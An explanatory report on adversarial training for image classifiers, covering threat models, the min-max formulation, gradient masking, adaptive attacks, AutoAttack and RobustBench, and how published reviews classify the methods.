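# Adversarial training methods: the main families and how robust each has proved

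## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, the developer alters inputs in ways that cause the network to make mistakes, and trains it to give the correct answer on the altered versions. The method addresses a weakness found across architectures and applications, in which an attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to notice and completely change the network's answer. Researchers first developed the method mainly for image classifiers, and most of the evidence still concerns them, although researchers also apply it to language models.

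### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses its weights, written θ, to compute a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

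A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the prediction is when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so it is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights θ, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many examples.

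An attacker can use the same gradient method, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss would rise if one colour value rose. Changing each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss pushes the network towards a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes ordinary training as minimising the loss over the weights θ, and the attack as maximising it over a small change to the input x.

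### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The exact smallest change is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. This produced adversarial examples for every network and image they tried.

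Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. Adversarial examples built against one network fooled the other in 7% or 20% of cases, depending on the direction. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can therefore build a substitute and try examples that fool it on the original.

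The general problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces early work to 1988 and notes that researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004.

Linear classifiers are also the easiest place to see how a tiny change can have a large effect. Take two classes and a score w·x, the sum of each input value multiplied by its weight, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. Suppose the attacker may move each input value by at most ε. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves an input up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight,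 and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No perturbation within the limit can shift the score further. With 3,072 inputs, an average |w| of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, although no input moves by more than 0.031. Any image whose score lay within 0.96 of zero can change class. If the attacker picked the direction of each move by coin toss, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with equal-sized weights the typical shift would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. Doubling the number of inputs at the same average weight and ε doubles the worst-case shift.

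Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. (That is a large budget, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the perturbed ones.) They proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The proposal led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes very little compute. It moves each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

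The attack works, and the arithmetic behind it holds for linear classifiers, but it is less clear how much of the vulnerability of deep networks that arithmetic explains. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided a network's input space into the regions within which its output is exactly linear. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that predict the label but do not match human perception.

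### Threat models, norms and budgets

To test a defence against "small changes", researchers must define what counts as small. They do so in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

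An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Some mistakes may not matter. For example, a malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless but has little reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or works through a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks. White-box evaluation has become the most common kind. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because it permits the strongest attacks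 and so gives the most accurate measurement.

For images, researchers usually specify what the attacker may change using a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three most widely used norms, ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and their general formula also covers ℓ1. The table gives the size of two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image under all four norms.

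| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any single value | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean distance: the square root of the summed squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, allows a faint change to the whole image but not a single bright spot. An ℓ2 budget of 1 allows the bright spot but not the faint change. Robustness under one norm therefore doesn't establish robustness under another, and even within one norm a result holds only up to the stated ε. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, likewise warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or attacker objectives.

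Norm bounds are a convenience, and real attackers need not stay within them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and that robustness to small norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend these threat models because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That seems a fair defence of norm bounds as a minimum standard, but it does not make a high score evidence of security in use.

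### Training as a min-max problem

The idea of training on adversarial examples dates from the paper that named them. In it, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the training data of a small MNIST network. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits, and test error fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% for the best alternative they cite for a network of that size. They saw gains only when they also generated adversarial versions of the network's internal activations.

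Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% to 90%, which fits the coin-toss calculation above. The 17.9% was measured against the same attack used in training, so it doesn't show how well the network would resist stronger ones.

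Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. In practice the developer draws a batch of training images, searches for a damaging perturbation of each, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats with a new batch. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies updating at the worst point, although deep networks do not meet its conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this in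 their MIT notes and defend the procedure on the grounds that it works in practice.

The formula is appealing because it targets a whole class of attacks. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image produces a large loss, whichever method the attacker uses, but this holds only for the true maximum, not an estimate of it.

A linear classifier gives the true maximum at no cost. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and use the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant offset. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the correct class's margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights from the worked example. The inner problem disappears, and adversarial training amounts to minimising the average of

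log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The classifier now has to be right by a margin of more than ε‖w‖₁. This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in adversarial training the penalty sits inside the loss and can fade once the margin is large enough, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

Deep networks have no such formula. The best perturbation of a linear score always sits at a corner of the allowed box, and the signs of the weights determine which of the 2³⁰⁷² corners. In a deep network, the effective weights change across the box, the loss can have many separate peaks, and the gradient at the original image describes only its immediate surroundings. Finding the highest peak is usually intractable, so developers search for a high one, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which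 takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. The loss found this way is at most the true worst case and may be lower, so a network can do well against the perturbations found in training and still be fooled by others.

### Related defences

Adversarial training changes only a classifier's weights, not how people use it. Input purification adds a step that tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Detection methods try to flag adversarial inputs, which is as hard as building a robust classifier, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite. Certified defences prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer on a given input. Adversarial training cannot provide such a proof, as *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) stresses. In *Provable Defenses against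 Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, for example, Wong and Kolter (2017) construct a region that contains every activation an allowed perturbation could cause, but is larger and simpler than the exact set, and train against its worst point. This overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas the search for adversarial examples used in adversarial training underestimates it.

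### Five families of adversarial training

Most variants of adversarial training change one or two parts of the min-max problem, and this report groups them into five families by the part they change. Published reviews divide the field differently. For example, *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three headings: data, network design and training configuration. The five families overlap because many of the stronger methods combine several changes.

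- Projected gradient methods concern the search: they use many small gradient steps to find a perturbation with a high loss.
- Regularisation-based methods alter the loss, typically by adding a penalty for any gap between the network's output on an image and its output on the perturbed version.
- Ensemble methods alter the number of models, either by training several networks to resist attacks together or by borrowing adversarial examples from other networks.
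- Data-centric methods alter the training set, through extra real images, synthetic images or stronger augmentation.
- Representation-level methods work on the network's internal activations, by perturbing them directly or by training them to stay stable under changes to the input.

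## How robustness is measured and how weak attacks mislead

The ideal measure for comparing the five families is true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), and no known method could do it efficiently for large ones. Researchers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because another attack might find an adversarial example. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

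Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 clean images correctly. Attack A fools it on 30 of those 85, and attack B on 28. A researcher who ran only A would report a robust accuracy of 55%, and one who ran only B would report 57%. Both attacks succeed on 23 images, only A on another 7, and only B on another 5, so together they fool the classifier on 35. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 50%. Averaging the two results would give 56%, which is too high because A alone reduces accuracy to 55%. A third attack could lower the 50% bound but not raise it.

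Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound. The two are occasionally close. For one MNIST network trained for certification, a proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and the best attacks in a 2020 evaluation reduced accuracy to 93.96%. More often the certified bound is far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification, so Croce and colleagues rank networks by the upper bound.

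### Gradient masking

An attack can miss adversarial examples because the evaluator gave it too few steps or a badly chosen step size. It can also miss them because of gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

Large scores can accidentally make PGD fail on a network that is not robust. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and its only rival a score of 3, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so every prediction stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable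 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found nearly the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD had little effect, but the same attack worked once the scores were divided by a constant.

The best-known study of the problem is by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the masking had three causes, each of which they found a way around:

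- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression of the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to get its output, but replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that merely cleans up the image, the approximation can be no step at all, since the cleaned image is close to the original.
- Randomised defences give a different gradient on every run. Averaging the gradient over many runs recovers a usable direction.
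- Defences that process the image through a long loop can make gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Here the attacker can rewrite the input in terms of other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves it unchanged.

These techniques defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients reduced the accuracy to zero.

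The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. The claims for the other defence, cascade adversarial training, were much weaker, and it kept about 15% accuracy at half that ε, where PGD training kept over 70%.

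Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, had a published robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the figure for adversarial training alone. This was probably because the designers trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the training included no strong adversarial examples.

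Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely, so accuracy should reach zero.
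- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is weak evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. It doesn't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues said when they published it.

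Masking is also why a defence needs black-box tests even when its designers claim white-box robustness. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) attacked nine defences without access to their weights. They labelled training images by querying the defended model, trained a substitute on those labels and built adversarial examples against the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over no defence.

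### Adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with some adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these evaluations were good enough. They chose thirteen defences accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on all thirteen whatever the outcome. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, noted why the original evaluation might have fallen short, and used those notes to build an attack within the designers' stated threat model.

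They circumvented all thirteen defences, meaning that accuracy fell well below the published figure, though not always to zero. Most of the defences ended up no better than an undefended baseline. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Some of the failures show how easily a careful evaluation can go wrong.

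k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the loss jumps between small plateaus and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. A network that combined k-WTA with adversarial training fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

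Another defence, with a published detection rate of 71.4%, was designed to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and checking whether the class scores changed abnormally. Standard attacks are detectable this way because they produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the defence detected none of the examples.

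The evaluation the researchers had most expected to hold up tested a set of adversarially trained detectors, one per class. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attacker can increase that score by raising every class's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise this loss without fooling the classifier. Attacking each wrong class in turn fixed the problem, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD training.

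In another case, the designers' PGD code mistakenly left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because two loss functions that usually give attack success rates within a few percentage points of each other gave 8.5% and 32%.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the designers of these defences had not shown that they worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. They also found repeatedly that adding a defence to adversarial training made networks less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding. This seems the most useful result for judging the methods in later sections, because it means that a new component has to beat plain adversarial training under an attack that takes the component into account.

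### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take experts time to build, and two experts may build different ones, which makes it hard to compare dozens of defences. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size and so avoids the poorly chosen step sizes that weaken ordinary PGD. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range for each pixel value. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

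One version of APGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to resist the scaling problem described above. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores, the basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to use. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries up to nine wrong classes one at a time, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

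The third attack, a targeted version of FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. It uses the gradients of the scores, not of a loss, and can work where gradient masking defeats PGD. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone cannot stop it.

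The table gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured with each part on five networks. Besides those already introduced, it includes a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang (2019). All figures are percentages, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
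| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, as expected if the network's gradients are sound. On the network with badly scaled scores, the attack using cross-entropy loss fails but the one using DLR loss works. FAB leaves k-WTA's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as with no attack, but Square lowers it. Together, the four attacks make the Wang and Zhang network misclassify about 2% more of the test images than the best single attack does, which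 shows the benefit of combining them. Square is the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks.

The choice of loss seems to matter more than APGD's improved step size. Averaged over 43 networks, robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Switching to APGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy only to 54.00%.

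Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For randomised defences, they averaged gradients over repeated runs, and seven of nine results dropped by more than 10 points. Standard adversarial training lost only about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and was more robust than several defences with higher published figures.

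### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues, who run it, fix the dataset and perturbation budget for each ranking (for example, ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet) and rerun AutoAttack themselves. An entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, although Croce and colleagues may temporarily list a network without its weights and mark it as unverified.

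Croce and colleagues also restrict which models can enter their ranking. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Each rule excludes a kind of defence that tends to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude some defences that might work, including many kinds of input purification. Croce and colleagues accept this possible bias because they have no reliable standard test for such defences, and say they will lift the rules if one appears.

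AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even within the rules. Square should lower robust accuracy very little after three white-box attacks, so the software prints a warning if the drop exceeds 0.2 percentage points. The k-WTA network prompted this warning. AutoAttack had measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, and running Square with 30 random starts instead of one cut that to 7.40%. When a warning appears, Croce and colleagues flag the entry and try adaptive attacks. The leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, and RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

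### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. A fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack has the same weakness, and designers may tune their defences to it, even unintentionally. AutoAttack's designers had tested four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. On two of those four, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while an adaptive attack succeeded completely.

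An adaptive attacker can change the goal of the attack as well as search harder. AutoAttack searches only for inputs that change the predicted label. If a defence also rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker must both change the label and avoid rejection, and AutoAttack has no objective that combines the two. An adaptive attacker can also find the one component that a complicated defence depends on, or see from the code that a processing step only disrupts the gradients.

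These limits matter much less for deterministic classifiers with adversarially trained weights and no added components, which are the subject of most of this report. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries that Croce and colleagues show in their paper, adding a further targeted attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points. AutoAttack seems to estimate robustness well for such networks but poorly for defences that add detectors, randomness or purification.

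*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which searches for a good combination of AutoAttack's component attacks instead of using AutoAttack's hand-picked one. This automates the choice among known attacks, but not the work of studying a new defence and devising an attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could do that work, however sophisticated. Their argument is convincing for any attack fixed in advance, but it doesn't rule out a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

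### Faster attacks and new diagnostics

Strong evaluation takes a lot of computation, because the usual advice is to give PGD 1,000 steps or more per image. Using fewer steps risks making a network look robust only because the attack had too little time to succeed. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found a way to stop early without weakening the attack. PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum always makes the same move from the same point, so once it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same cycle forever and the evaluator can stop. On robust images, it often ends up alternating between two points on the edge of the allowed box.

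On twelve robust networks from RobustBench, stopping PGD when it fell into a cycle gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet networks and by up to 96% on CIFAR networks, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, where PGD rarely fell into a cycle. Stopping as soon as an image is misclassified also saves steps, because successful attacks usually succeed within three steps.

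Doldo and colleagues also report that their PGD beat APGD on five of seven CIFAR networks, but this result is doubtful because their APGD runs look weaker than they should have been. On one network, their APGD attack left 69.35% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% using APGD with the same loss and fewer steps, on what appears to be the same network, since both report a clean accuracy of 89.69%. The speed-up doesn't depend on this comparison.

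In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) studied whether the path that PGD takes reveals more than the final accuracy does. Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, with PGD at ε = 0.1 or 0.2, and recorded every step of later attacks. The average loss curves of the two networks looked alike, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not track robustness and that the number of steps before the network misclassifies an image is a better guide.

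The comparison does not really support this, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and would be expected to have similar curves. The evidence from gradient alignment, which measures how closely the gradients at successive steps point the same way, is stronger. Early in the attack, alignment averaged 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, even though the two were about equally robust at that ε. So smooth, consistent gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness, at least in small networks like these.

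### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Find the dataset, norm and ε before comparing two figures. Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 kept 73% accuracy at that budget and 8% at twice the budget.
- Look for the clean accuracy, and for that of an ordinary network on the same data. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds these ordinary baselines because RobustBench does not list them.
- Check which attacks the evaluators ran. For a deterministic classifier, AutoAttack is the minimum, and results from FGSM or a few dozen steps of PGD say little.
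- If they ran several attacks, make sure that they counted an image as robust only when it survived all of them.
- If the defence includes a detector, randomness, purification or a step without a useful gradient, look for an adaptive attack on the whole system, preferably by people who did not design it.
- See whether accuracy falls to zero as ε grows. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing.
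- Compare the result with plain adversarial training on the same architecture and data, under the same attack.
- Prefer claims with public code and weights, since others can then try to refute them.

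## How the reviews classify the methods and what they conclude

Of the several reviews of adversarial training, four cover the subject in detail, mainly for image classifiers, and each sorts the methods differently. The reviewers agree on the field's main difficulties, but they do not settle which of the five families is the most robust. The robustness figures they compile come from tests that differ in attack, budget, network and dataset.

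### How the reviewers chose their papers

In a strictly systematic review, the reviewers publish their search terms and their rules for including papers, and report how many papers they found and kept, so that others can repeat the search and check for missed papers. Of the four main reviews, only *Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2022) meets this standard. The three reviewers searched Engineering Village, a tool that covers 14 engineering databases, for papers that matched four groups of terms: one for neural networks, one for adversarial training or robust optimisation, one for defending or resisting, and one for adversarial examples or attacks. They found 238 papers and, after applying their inclusion and exclusion rules, kept 78, published between 2016 and 2021.

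The other three are narrative reviews, whose authors chose the papers by their own judgement:

- Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*
- Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Robust Adversarial Training in Pattern Recognition*
- Zhao and colleagues, whose 2024 survey has a different Zhao as its first author

All three teams call their reviews systematic, but none describes a literature search. Readers therefore can't tell whether a method is missing because it failed, because it was obscure or because the reviewers didn't find it.

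A search protocol controls which papers enter a review, but it does not by itself correct robust accuracy figures that gradient masking has inflated. AutoAttack appeared only in 2020, so many of the 78 papers in the systematic review probably relied on weaker attacks. The systematic review is therefore not much better than the narrative ones for ranking methods.

Some broader reviews treat adversarial training as one defence among many. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, sort attacks and defences by stage of development: data collection, training, evaluation and deployment. They searched four databases, most recently in March 2026, found 437 sources, removed 25 duplicates and ended with 253 references. They publish their search terms and selection rules, but under one rule they include "highly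 cited articles published in reputable venues", which requires a lot of judgement. Their search terms include "certified robustness" and several kinds of attack but not "adversarial training", so their references are a poor sample of work on adversarial training.

In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) group defences for image classification and object detection by general approach, and list the attacks and datasets on which each has worked. They also compare ten earlier surveys of defences, published between 2018 and 2023, and report that only two of these include a comparison with previous surveys. Vassilev and colleagues organise the 2025 NIST taxonomy around attacks. They treat adversarial training as one possible mitigation and don't rank its variants.

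### Four ways of sorting the methods

Bai and colleagues sort the methods under six headings, with a seventh for everything else. Regularisation, ensemble and semi-supervised methods correspond closely to three of the families in this report. Semi-supervised methods add unlabelled images to the training set. The other three headings concern the search for perturbations, and this report groups them with the projected gradient methods. Curriculum methods start with weak attacks and strengthen them as training proceeds, adaptive-budget methods choose a separate ε for each image, and efficient methods reduce the computation the search needs.

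Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud classify methods by the attack that generates the training examples. Their headings include FGSM, PGD (grouped with the basic iterative method, which is similar but lacks PGD's random starting point), older optimisation-based attacks, generative models, ensembles and newly designed perturbations. The PGD heading covers much of the field because so many researchers use that attack. It includes regularisation and training on unlabelled images, although either can be combined with another attack. The scheme is easy to apply because researchers normally name the attack they use, but it does not show whether they changed the search, the loss or the data.

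Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud use five of the six headings from Bai and colleagues' review, published a year earlier, as subheadings under PGD, and give the sixth, ensembles, its own heading. They cite that review, so the similarity between the two schemes is not independent evidence that the field divides naturally in this way.

Qian and colleagues begin with theory. Close to an image x, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

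L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. As with a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is then the FGSM one, and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. Putting this into the min-max problem gives

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ ].

To a first-order approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. An ℓ2 limit on the perturbation leads to a penalty on the gradient's ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ1 limit leads to a penalty on its largest entry in absolute value. Qian and colleagues take this result from a 2015 paper that Huang co-wrote.

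The formula shows why the projected gradient and regularisation families are closely related. It is less useful as a general theory of adversarial training, because a deep network's loss may not stay nearly linear within the budget. Qian and colleagues themselves report that networks trained on FGSM examples remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps.

They then sort 23 methods into three groups. The "conventional" group has fourteen, including FGSM and PGD training, ensembles and most of the faster variants. The "manifold" group has five, which take account of the overall shape of the data, for example by keeping the network's output or internal activations smooth around each image. The last group has four, which aim to carry robustness over from training images to new ones (robust generalisation).

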